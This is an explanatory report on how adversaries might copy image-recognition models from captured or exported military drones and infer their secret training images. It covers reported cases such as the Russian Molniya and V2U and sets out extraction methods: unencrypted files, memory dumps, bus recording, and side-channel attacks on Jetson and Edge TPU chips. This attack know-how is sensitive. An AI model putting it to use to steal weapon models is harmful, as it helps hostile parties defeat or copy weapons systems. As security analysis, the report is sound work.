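# Model extraction and training-data inference from captured or exported military AI

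## What does a fielded military AI system contain that an enemy would want?

Many military drones, and some munitions and gun turrets, now carry a small computer that runs an image-recognition model. The model takes in camera frames and outputs the type and position of objects in them, such as tanks and lorries. Militaries call this automatic target recognition. An enemy can copy the model by obtaining its architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations it performs, and its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which together determine what it does.

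An enemy can get such a computer when a drone comes down on the enemy's side of the front, or when a government exports the system and the buyer opens it up. The enemy may want to reuse the model, or to find out which vehicles it recognises and how to fool it. A less obvious target is the secret military images that developers use to train some of these models. The weights depend on those images, so someone who studies the weights may learn something about the images.

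### Where the images come from

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented source. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes a collection that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering that June. It holds more than 500,000 hours of drone video, including thermal-infrared video, with labels for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train models on it. The company did not say who supplied the footage.

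Ukraine's government also provides battlefield data through its own training platform, Avengers Labs. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, describes the platform as built around 5 million annotated battlefield frames. Most come from DELTA, the military's combat-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. Ukraine also has a large supply of raw footage. The Japan Times (2024) reported that one nonprofit system, OCHI, had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022.

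Companies that use Avengers Labs train models on its frames without taking copies away. A Ukrainian defence official told United24 Media, in *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, that developers "submit their training and validation code to a secure platform", where the training happens. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British firms may train on the data, which stays inside Ukraine's protected system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes this as secure training without direct access to sensitive databases.

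The trained model, however, leaves on the drone. Common uses that the ministry lists include drones that steer themselves through the last stage of the flight after an operator picks a target, and drones that enter an assigned area and find a target on their own. Ukraine therefore restricts access to the images but sends weights computed from them towards the enemy. Whether that matters depends on how much of the images a skilled person can work out from the weights.

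### From images to weights

Before training, people mark and name each object in each frame, which is slow work. The team behind Avengers Labs used volunteers and private companies for it, and wrote rules so that everyone recorded details such as resolution and season in the same way. This account comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The team also set aside a collection for testing, which included tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

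A hypothetical recogniser for a thermal camera serves as an example here. It distinguishes 12 classes of vehicle and has 25 million weights. Its makers started from a base model, a general model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. That dataset consists of 20,000 images that a government has classified as secret.

The engineers first replace the last layer of the base model with a new one that has 12 outputs, one for each vehicle class. They then feed in a training image. The network multiplies and adds its way through the layers and arrives at 12 probabilities that sum to one. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the correct class, the error, or loss, is

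L = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, a confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) costs about 0.1 and a bad miss (*p* = 0.1) about 2.3. For every weight *w*, the training program works out how the loss would change if *w* changed slightly, and shifts *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this update over all 20,000 images, usually many times. Then training stops and the weights stay fixed. On the drone, the model only runs the forward calculation, from image to probabilities.

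During training, each weight typically takes up 32 bits, so the example's weights take up 100 megabytes. To fit the model on a small chip, engineers commonly round each weight to one of 256 levels and store it in 8 bits. They also store a few scale factors, which convert the levels back to approximate values. This reduces the example's weights to 25 megabytes, less than many phone videos.

If each training image is 640 by 512 pixels at 16 bits per pixel, the full set comes to about 13 gigabytes uncompressed, more than 500 times the size of the weight file. With only 1,250 weights for each 327,680-pixel image, the weights cannot be an archive of the whole set, and much of what they encode comes from the public base model. They may still hold a good deal about particular images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that neural networks tend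 to memorise training data, and that this partly explains why researchers have reconstructed training samples from some of them.

The example broadly resembles Ukrainian practice. CSIS found that developers there build small models on small datasets, often with open-source vision software, because small models run on cheap chips and retrain quickly. Not every fielded model is trained on secret data, though. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit that recognises objects including infantry, civilian cars, artillery and tanks, was trained on open-source data. An enemy could still use its weights to copy or fool it, but could not recover classified images from them.

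### Why the model has to travel with the weapon

Drones that recognise targets carry the model weights on board because the radio link is unreliable, even though the weights would be far safer in a data centre. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, so the pilot loses the drone on its final approach. Hills and buildings also cut the signal, and commands can lag by two or three seconds. A target-recognition model on a distant server would lose its video at the same moment as the pilot, but an onboard computer can lock on to the target from outside the jammed zone and fly the rest of the way alone. Ukrainian units and companies told CSIS that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent.

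Those figures come from interviews and should be treated as rough, but the reasoning behind them is widely shared. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Some drones appear designed to work without any link to an operator. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, analysts examining Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted found computing hardware able to run AI but none of the radio parts an operator would need. Such designs remain unusual, and Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) finds that drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement.

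The hardware is ordinary. Ukrainian firms sell modules smaller than a bar of soap that contain a chip, software and sometimes a camera. One company's module costs $50 to $100. The most widely fielded chips for this purpose are Nvidia's Jetsons, and GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* reports that China and Russia use them too. A Russian engineer who opens a captured drone may therefore already know the board inside.

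GovAI, a research organisation, also expects that leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run locally in combat zones, because someone could steal the weights. For now the problem mostly concerns small, specialised models, since the largest ones do not fit on a drone.

### What is in the device's storage

The contents vary between designs. A drone that recognises targets and navigates by itself would typically hold most of the following.

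| Item | What it does | What a reader of the storage sees |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Reads the camera, runs the model, steers the drone | Machine code, sometimes with readable scripts |
| Model file | Turns a frame into class probabilities | The architecture, and millions of numbers with no evident meaning |
| Class names | Translate "output 7" into the name of a vehicle | Plain text |
| Preprocessing settings | Resize each frame and scale its brightness or temperature values for the model | Plain numbers |
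| Map images and route | Let the drone find its position without satellite navigation | Pictures and coordinates |
| Keys and codes | Decrypt software, unlock functions, authenticate radio messages | Usable secrets, unless a protected chip holds them |
| Logs | Record flights, detections and faults | Dated entries |

The map images can be extensive. Ukraine's long-range strike drones compare camera images with satellite and terrain data loaded before take-off. According to CSIS, a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners often work out from large amounts of intelligence, some of it from allies. Anyone who opens these files can plot the route on a map without using machine learning.

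Encryption can make this material harder to extract. CSIS reports that opponents can copy drone hardware within weeks and that encrypted AI software slows them down considerably. However, the device has to decrypt the model each time the drone flies. Some products also restrict use. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission. The PIN stops a captor from switching on the targeting function, but depending on the design, it may not protect the stored files.

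Reading a neural network's weights does not in itself reveal what the network has learned. Older recognisers compared the sensor picture with stored templates, and a person could look at a template and see what it showed. In a neural network, the information about a particular tank's appearance is spread across millions of weights, so no file contains the tank's heat image. A system's target library is the set of objects it can name and what it holds about their appearance. In a neural network system, the names are in a text file, but the weights only imply each object's signature, the characteristic pattern it presents to a sensor, such as its heat image or radar return.

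Other facts are also only implicit. The example recogniser has no log showing what share of the 20,000 images came from night flights, or whether a particular photograph of a depot was among them. If the weights hold traces of such facts, an analyst has to find them by experiment. Deleting files does little to prevent this. Without the class names, output 7 still responds to the same vehicle, and an analyst can identify that vehicle by testing the recogniser on pictures of known vehicles.

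### The names of the attacks

Researchers have separate terms for the things an analyst might try:

- Model extraction is obtaining a working copy of a model, either by weight readout (copying or deriving the weights from the storage, memory or physical emissions of a device in hand) or by query extraction (rebuilding the model from the answers it gives to chosen inputs).
- Model inversion is constructing inputs, such as images, that show what a model learned about a class or a training record.
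- Membership inference is deciding whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Property inference is learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of images taken at night.

Training-data inference covers inversion, membership inference and property inference. An analyst who has the model's weights has white-box access, while one who can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs has black-box access.

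The technical literature uses these terms in different ways. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows the training data as well as the weights, and uses "gray-box" for one who has the weights without the data. It also uses "model inversion" more narrowly, for producing typical likenesses of a class, and calls recovering individual records "data reconstruction".

NIST observes that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger attacks than one who can only query the model. Someone with a captured drone would therefore try to read out the weights first. If that works, the analyst no longer needs the drone and can run every later experiment on a copy of the model on an ordinary computer, as often as necessary and out of the owner's sight.

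### Battlefield loss and export

How much an analyst can learn depends a good deal on how the device was obtained. A drone lost in battle has usually crashed, burned or been shot, and a one-way attack drone that worked as intended has blown up. A captured drone comes without manuals or passwords, and its owner may have fitted anti-tamper measures, which are engineered to prevent or delay this kind of study. Ukrainian developers retrain their models continually as decoys and camouflage change, so a copied model soon falls behind the one in use. Some of the contents stay useful for longer, such as the location of a tank's engine or a secret photograph, because a software update doesn't change where the engine is or make the photograph public.

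Battlefield losses can give an enemy many drones to examine. Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 had AI features. Its Ministry of Defence has since said, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that it aims to equip 100 percent of front-line drones with computer vision and AI. The country built more than 1.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2024. If all of them had flown with a computer running a recognition model, and one in five had failed to hit its target, more than 300,000 of those computers would have come down in a year. Most would be useless to an analyst, but one readable storage chip is enough to copy a model that thousands of drones share.

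An export customer starts from a much better position. The hardware is intact and comes with manuals, chargers and training. The customer may lawfully own it for years, and can point the camera at anything and record the response. A customer with several units can also risk ruining one while learning how to open the next. A contract may forbid such testing and disassembly, but the seller has few ways to check. Civilian manufacturers face a similar situation. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes companies that put trained models on cameras, drones and cars, where no interface exposes the weights but users the companies may have no reason to trust have the whole device.

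An exported system can also be captured in battle. CSIS reports that by early 2025 the German-founded firm Quantum Systems had more than 500 of its Vector reconnaissance drones deployed in Ukraine, each carrying a Jetson computer, and the American company Skydio had shipped about 1,000 drones. Ukraine is a friendly customer with good reason to keep the drones safe, but it flies them within reach of Russian forces. The supplier's exposure, meaning the likelihood that an adversary obtains the system, therefore depends on the war the customer is fighting as well as on the customer's good faith.

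## What has been recovered from captured systems so far?

Thousands of drones come down where the other side can collect them, but there is little public information about what anyone has read from their computers. In the clearest case, Ukrainian specialists opened files from a Russian attack drone and learned which kinds of objects it looked for. For most other captured weapons, public reports identify the parts but include little about the software.

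### The Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. Between May and July 2026 Russia tested an autonomous version over Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. On 6 July one of these drones exploded near a petrol station and killed three people.

The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. According to *NYT*, a summary by the Russian exile news site Meduza, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones.

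Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the computer had no encryption. Experts could therefore view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and read code that showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise and attack. They could do this by simply reading the files, without querying the model or running any of the inference attacks that researchers have developed.

Journalists could check only part of this. Officials showed them the wreckage of two drones, and the journalists photographed the Nvidia module in each. The Insider, an investigative news site, reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin. The account of what the files contained comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising the case. But the claim is technically unremarkable, since anyone with the right cables can read an unencrypted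 drive that still works.

It is less clear which drone the files came from. Meduza attributes them to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Other drones in these attacks failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so their storage would have been in better condition.

Accounts of the target list also vary. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the specialists found the system recognised object categories including petrol station infrastructure. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) refers to readable code showing a "propane-tank classifier", but also says only that propane tanks were the most likely target. The safest reading is that the specialists saw the names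 of some target types.

Those names did not explain Russia's purpose. Local air defence officials told The New York Times that the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but said they did not know why.

These press accounts describe the images and the code but do not mention the weights. If the specialists could browse the rest of the storage, they could presumably have copied the model file too, but that is a guess.

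Most Molniyas would offer less to copy. CSIS describes much simpler guidance on earlier mass-produced versions, in which the operator locks on to a target and the computer then follows a moving patch of high contrast without classifying it. Much of the press uses "AI" loosely enough to include such a drone, but it needs no list of target types and may hold no trained recognition model.

### Russian weapons known mainly by their parts

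The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres. Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) published its findings on the drone on 9 June 2025, about four months after the drone's first known use in combat. HUR listed a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a single satellite-navigation module and equipment for the mobile phone network.

In the passages that Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* quotes, HUR said the drone "likely" navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) also treated the drone's AI abilities as conditional on the Ukrainian reports being true. This caution is sensible because a Jetson on a circuit board shows that a drone could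 run a recognition model, but not whether it did or what the model recognised.

In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, a Canadian drone expert who goes by "Roy" says the V2U uses a 100-gigabyte solid-state drive and a laser range finder to follow the terrain when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The drive could hold 4,000 copies of the 25-megabyte example model in the previous section. If it was nearly full, maps or recorded video probably took up most of the space.

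Analysts have also obtained at least some of the V2U's software. CSIS cites "analysis of recovered software" as a sign that Russia is working on further versions, including one for carrying supplies. It also reports, tentatively, that the drone runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a widely used open-source program that detects and classifies objects in images.

The findings on the V2U go beyond a parts list, but the details are uncertain. CSIS says its network recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but a standard YOLOv5 model does classify what it finds. CSIS also identifies the board as a Leetop A603, not an A203. Russia may have changed the design between batches, or one of the accounts may contain a mistake. The V2U's class list and weights are not public.

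Wrecks from different months can show how a design is changing. According to CSIS, the V2Us without a radio link to an operator date from October and November 2025, while those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems for the mobile network.

There is less evidence about the Shahed variant. The Shahed-136 is a larger, Iranian-designed attack drone, and on 19 June 2025 the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov released photographs of one with a camera and a Jetson Orin computer. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that it also had a radio modem that let an operator steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. Militarnyi says that the computer compared objects in the camera footage with preloaded models, either to guide the drone at the end of its flight or to select a target automatically. Photographs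 of a circuit board do not show which of these functions the software performed.

HUR's notice about the S-71M Monochrome, a Russian air-launched cruise missile, is similarly limited. In the notice, dated 12 August, the agency says its specialists identified a Jetson Orin in the missile and that this "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026). The Insider reports that markings on the module date it to March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

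In October 2026, Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, warned that Russia's Geran drones, its own version of the Shahed, navigate using stored Google map imagery, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). He named the source of the images, which suggests that somebody had looked at them, though he could have learned this in other ways.

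The published information emphasises parts largely because of its purpose, which HUR says is to help Ukraine and its partners identify foreign technology in Russian weapons and stop the supply. The notice about the S-71M accompanied 35 newly identified components from several weapons. A chip's maker and production date help sanctions investigators. A list of what the model can recognise would mostly help people trying to hide from it, and Ukraine can give them the list privately.

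### American systems in Russian and Iranian hands

Russia has captured and taken apart at least one Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Swift Beat, a company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet, which costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which relays a report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, says Russia has reverse-engineered the hardware but does not have the software that makes the drone work.

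Probably no one outside the Russian laboratory could be sure of that. The drone needs the software on board to recognise targets by itself, but the software could be out of reach if the crash destroyed the storage, if the drone erased it, or if the decryption key was in a chip that the Russians could not open. Swift Beat would know which protections it had built in, but not whether they had worked on this drone. Pictures of the dismantled parts would not help either, because a drive looks the same after it has been copied.

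Both sides also have reasons not to dispute the reassuring account. Ukraine and its supplier would like customers and soldiers to believe that the secrets are safe. If Russian engineers had read the software, they would benefit from keeping quiet, because an announcement would prompt Swift Beat to change it. The report may be right, but outsiders can't easily check a claim about what Russian laboratories have recovered.

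In September 2026, Reuters reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had recovered a Dive-LD, a 19-foot autonomous underwater vehicle made by the American company Anduril. It had malfunctioned while surveying waters near the Strait of Hormuz for the US Navy. Iran's embassy in Hyderabad joked about an "unboxing ceremony by our reverse engineers". According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, the Navy described the vehicle as defective and unclassified, and analysts thought it unlikely to give Iran a decisive advantage.

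"Unclassified" suggests that the Navy had not put formally secret material on board the Dive-LD, but the software could still be useful to a rival, as with ZIR, the Ukrainian kit trained on open data. Iran may reverse engineer the Dive-LD, but nothing in the reporting so far shows that it has read the vehicle's computer.

### The EP-3 and the RQ-170

Two older captures, which did not involve machine learning, show how hard it is for an owner to learn what was lost. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The 24 people on board tried to destroy the secret equipment and documents on the way down, but a damage assessment by the Navy and the National Security Agency, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that they had not finished. China released the crew after 11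 days but kept the aircraft for about three months and returned it in pieces. The assessors could not watch Chinese engineers examine it, so they inferred the losses from what had been on board and what the crew remembered destroying.

In December 2011, Iranian television showed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, and President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back. In April 2012, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a Revolutionary Guards commander, said Iranian engineers had decoded the drone's data. As proof, he recited details of its past maintenance and flights. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, doubted that Iran could do what it claimed.

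That dispute over the data was never publicly resolved, but in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and said that Iran had based its design on the RQ-170. Copying an airframe can be noticed once the copy flies, whereas a copied AI model can stay on a laboratory computer for years without the original's owner noticing.

### Has anyone inferred training data from a captured weapon?

None of the public reports on these weapons describes anyone learning about training data from the weights. Claims about how Russia trained its models come from other sources or cite none. Beskrestnov wrote in July 2026 that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya as a weapon trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. Neither man, as quoted by DroneXL, mentions an analysis of weights.

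CSIS comes closest to inferring training data in its discussion of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone. The Lancet can reportedly strike particular weak points on many kinds of vehicle, and CSIS takes this as a sign that its maker has collected extensive training data on both Ukrainian and Western equipment. This is an informal inference from reported performance, and it is too general to show whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

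Such work could easily be happening in secret. *Що бачить російський дрон* ("What a Russian drone sees"), Матюшенко's June 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, describes a Ukrainian electronic-warfare workshop, hidden from outsiders, where specialists almost continuously analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones. Such a workshop would have little reason to announce anything it learned about Russian training images, and a Russian laboratory with a Western drone would have even less reason to disclose its findings.

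A short calculation shows how little the silence proves. Let *p* be the probability an outsider initially gives to some laboratory having succeeded, and *q* the probability that a success would have become public by now. After hearing nothing, the outsider should revise the estimate to

P(success | silence) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 5 percent, the estimate falls only to about 49 percent. If *q* were 90 percent, meaning that successes nearly always became public, the estimate would fall to about 9 percent. These inputs are invented, but military intelligence work is surely much closer to the first case.

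Model extraction and training-data inference may also be rare because soldiers facing a new drone mainly want to know what it targets and how to stop it. In the Molniya's case, readable files answered the first question. Analysts would have more reason to attempt training-data inference on a model whose training images were secret and valuable, but no public report shows that a weapon carrying such a model has been captured.

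## How are weights read out of a device someone holds?

Ukrainian specialists could read the Molniya's files because nobody had encrypted them. On a better-protected drone, an analyst may have to look for the weights outside the stored files. When the drone starts up, its software copies the model file from the storage chip into working memory, decrypting it if necessary. For every camera frame, the weights then travel from memory to the processor, which does the multiplying and adding. An analyst can try to read the weights at each of these points.

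| Where the weights are | What an analyst may get | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | Architecture and exact weights, if the file is unencrypted | A storage chip that still works |
| Working memory | Architecture and exact weights, even if the stored file is encrypted | A running device that has loaded the model, and a way to read its memory |
| Links between chips | The whole model if the traffic is unencrypted, otherwise perhaps the architecture | A running device and recording equipment |
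| Processor | The architecture, and sometimes a few exact weights | A running device, usually an identical second unit, and days or more of laboratory time |

Nobody would spend weeks measuring a processor if the file simply opened, so the harder methods matter mainly for encrypted models.

### Files in storage

The best figures on how often developers leave model files unprotected come from phones. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Nayan, Guo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) reviewed published methods of extracting models from devices and reran several of them. The researchers collected 16,500 models, roughly 3,000 of them distinct, from about 210,000 Android apps. About 49 percent of all the models had no protection, as did 34 percent of the distinct ones. The extraction tool's creators had reported 34 to 76 percent, depending on the app store, so this attack worked about as well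 as they had claimed.

Those percentages describe phone apps, and weapons makers have more to lose. Still, decryption time is a poor reason to leave a model file unencrypted. Nayan and colleagues found that a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. At that rate, the 25-megabyte example recogniser would take half a second. Storing the key safely is harder, because the device needs it to decrypt the model. Earlier researchers had found apps that shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted model.

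An analyst who copies the model file would also want the preprocessing settings and class names, which are usually in the same storage.

### Compiled and quantised formats

After training, a model file usually lists its layers in a standard form, and anyone with the right software can load it and continue training. Engineers often convert the file before putting it on a device. Some formats only support running the model forwards, from image to answer. A compiler can also turn the model into machine code for one kind of chip, merging neighbouring layers and dropping their names. The compiled file still contains the weights, because the chip needs them to run the model, but it no longer describes the architecture explicitly.

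Storing a model in a forward-only format or as compiled code slows an analyst down, though probably not for long. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that converted 92.6 percent of 244 real models from a forward-only phone format into a fully workable one. Another project used machine learning to turn compiled code back into editable models, with 99 percent accuracy on 18 networks. Those networks were common designs, and an unusual architecture might be harder to reconstruct, but drone developers often start from common designs too.

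The conversion matters because a workable model lets an analyst calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In the project on phone formats, attackers who could do this fooled the models 89 percent of the time by altering images slightly, compared with 10 percent for attackers who could not. An analyst who only wants to run the model may not need to convert it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also cite a tool that runs an app's model by reusing the app's own code, which worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

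Rounding the weights to 8 bits (quantisation) does not make them harder to read. An analyst who copies an 8-bit model gets exactly the weights that the drone flies with, so the copy gives the same answers. The file lacks the original 32-bit values. If the weights in one layer run from −0.5 to 0.5, the 256 available levels are about 0.004 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.002. That could blur some faint traces of the training data, but it hardly changes what the model recognises.

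### Working memory

A processor normally can't compute with encrypted weights, so a device running an encrypted model holds a readable copy in memory. Trusted execution environments, which isolate part of the processor, are meant to keep that copy out of reach. Without such an environment, stronger encryption of the stored file doesn't protect the copy in memory. One earlier project recovered a phone model from memory despite three layers of encryption.

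Nayan and colleagues tried that project's tool on ten encrypted models from their collection and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted the tool, and some never started their model. Others required a phone number from a particular country, or a local bank account, to enable the relevant function. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory, because it searched for text markers specific to certain file formats.

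If a captured drone's software decrypts the model only after the operator enters a PIN like VGI-9's, or only once the drone is flying, the decrypted weights won't be in memory while the drone sits on a workbench.

### Links between chips

In many computers the graphics processor, which does most of the arithmetic for neural networks, is a separate component that receives the weights over a connection on the circuit board. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack that recorded unencrypted traffic on such a connection and rebuilt the whole model with identical weights. The main limit was how much data the recording device could hold. A Jetson has its graphics processor on the same chip as the main processor, so this connection is not exposed, but the weights still travel to that chip from separate memory chips.

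Memory traffic can hint at a model's architecture even if an analyst can't read the data, because a large layer causes a longer run of memory reads than a small one. Some chips blur this pattern by compressing zeros before sending them, so the amount of traffic no longer matches the size of the layer.

Nayan and colleagues reran one tool that works from such patterns. It reproduced its published results on the original test models but failed on models from real apps, whose log files it could not process. A second tool, which recovers weights by provoking errors in memory chips, supported only four outdated kinds of hardware, and they could not run it on the app models.

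Many published attacks did worse on real models than their papers suggested, but most of the failures came from software incompatibility and don't show that the physical principle was wrong. To judge whether a project was reproducible, Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students at most a week to get faulty code working. A state laboratory that wanted the model from one type of drone could spend months rewriting the code for it.

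### Architecture from the processor's emissions

Even if the weights are encrypted everywhere outside the processor, an analyst can measure the processor while it works. Its power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions, which security researchers call side channels, vary slightly with the operations it performs and the numbers it handles.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs AI models on small devices. The team, from North Carolina State University, placed an electromagnetic probe on the chip and recorded its emissions as it ran a model whose design they did not know in advance.

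The recording gave the NC State team an estimate of the number of layers. According to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, they then compared the part of the recording from the first layer with 5,000 first-layer recordings made on an identical chip, and picked the closest match. Once they knew the first layer, they chose 5,000 candidates for the second, and so on through the last layer. Working one layer at a time makes the search possible. A 50-layer network with 5,000 options per layer has about 10^185 possible designs, but identifying it layer by layer would take only 250,000 comparisons.

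Kurian and colleagues identified the type of each layer, its number of nodes, the size and number of its filters, and similar settings with 99.91 percent accuracy. They did not extract the weights. The university's release describes recreating the model "or a very close surrogate", but an architecture without weights cannot recognise anything, so the copier would still have to train it or get the weights by another route. The 99.91 percent figure does not measure how often a stolen copy would agree with the original on images.

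Timing alone can also reveal a network's architecture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an attack on a mobile graphics processor that identified networks from how long each operation took. The attack was 97.2 percent accurate even when the operations' names were disguised.

For many drones, the model's architecture is not much of a secret. If the V2U does run YOLOv5, as CSIS tentatively reports, anyone can download the design. Knowing the architecture is useful mainly for getting the weights. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a separate review from the same USENIX conference, found that every published attempt to extract weights through physical side channels either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker already knew it. The attacks in the review also assume that the target has no countermeasures and the attacker has an identical device to practise on. Anyone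 can buy a second Edge TPU or Jetson, but a custom military chip would be much harder to find.

### Weights from the processor's emissions

To compute one output of a layer, the processor multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *w*ᵢ is the weight and *z*ᵢ is the total so far, starting from zero. When the new total replaces the old one in the chip, some bits flip between 0 and 1, and each flip uses a little energy. An analyst who knows the inputs can guess the weight, calculate how many bits should flip for each of many inputs, and check how well these predictions correlate with the measurements. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all is practical. The right guess should correlate best, and the analyst can then move on to the next weight.

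Cryptographers have long used this method, correlation power analysis, to steal encryption keys. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues applied it to the electromagnetic emissions of two Nvidia Jetson boards. On the older Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which is from the same family as the computers in several Russian weapons, they recovered 316 from the first layer. The measurements took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer, and processing them took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took about five or six minutes.

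At five minutes per weight, the example recogniser's 25 million weights would keep one computer busy for 238 years, or 1,000 computers for about three months. The true figure would be higher because weights in deeper layers are harder to extract. On the Orin Nano, the totals in those layers combine four 8-bit weights at a time, which raises the number of guesses from 256 to 4.3 billion. The researchers said that a full extraction exceeded their computing resources but not those of a well-funded state. Nvidia responded to the findings by recommending that users prevent physical access, but this advice is of little use once a drone has come down behind enemy lines.

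The technique has since improved. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on the Orin Nano. They attacked the specialised circuits that modern networks mostly use, which do more calculations in parallel and so add more noise to the signal from each one. By modelling the energy use of a group of parallel calculations together, they cut the average number of measurements needed to a few hundred thousand at most. In one example, combining several signals that depended on the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card through glass from a metre away, though someone who holds the device doesn't need that range.

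When the weights are 8-bit, both Jetson attacks require the attacker to choose the exact numbers that enter the network, so pointing the drone's camera at a scene would not be enough.

Other recent results are narrower. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack that aims to recover every bit of a 32-bit weight, but it targets the first weight of the first layer. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) notes that most attacks so far have focused on chips that do little in parallel. In earlier work on one highly parallel chip, extraction succeeded only in a simplified special case.

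The most serious challenge to this line of research is *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, written in November 2026 by a team that included three of the BarraCUDA researchers. They argue that recovering a few early weights is little evidence that a whole network can be extracted, and that no one has yet extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. The BarraCUDA tests had used random weights and had given the attack the correct earlier values for each new weight. The 2026 team simulated these conditions with a similar level of noise and recovered 86 percent of the first layer's weights exactly. When they switched to a trained network and made the attack rely on its own earlier guesses, exact recovery fell to 33.9 percent in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second, or about 5 weights out of 288.

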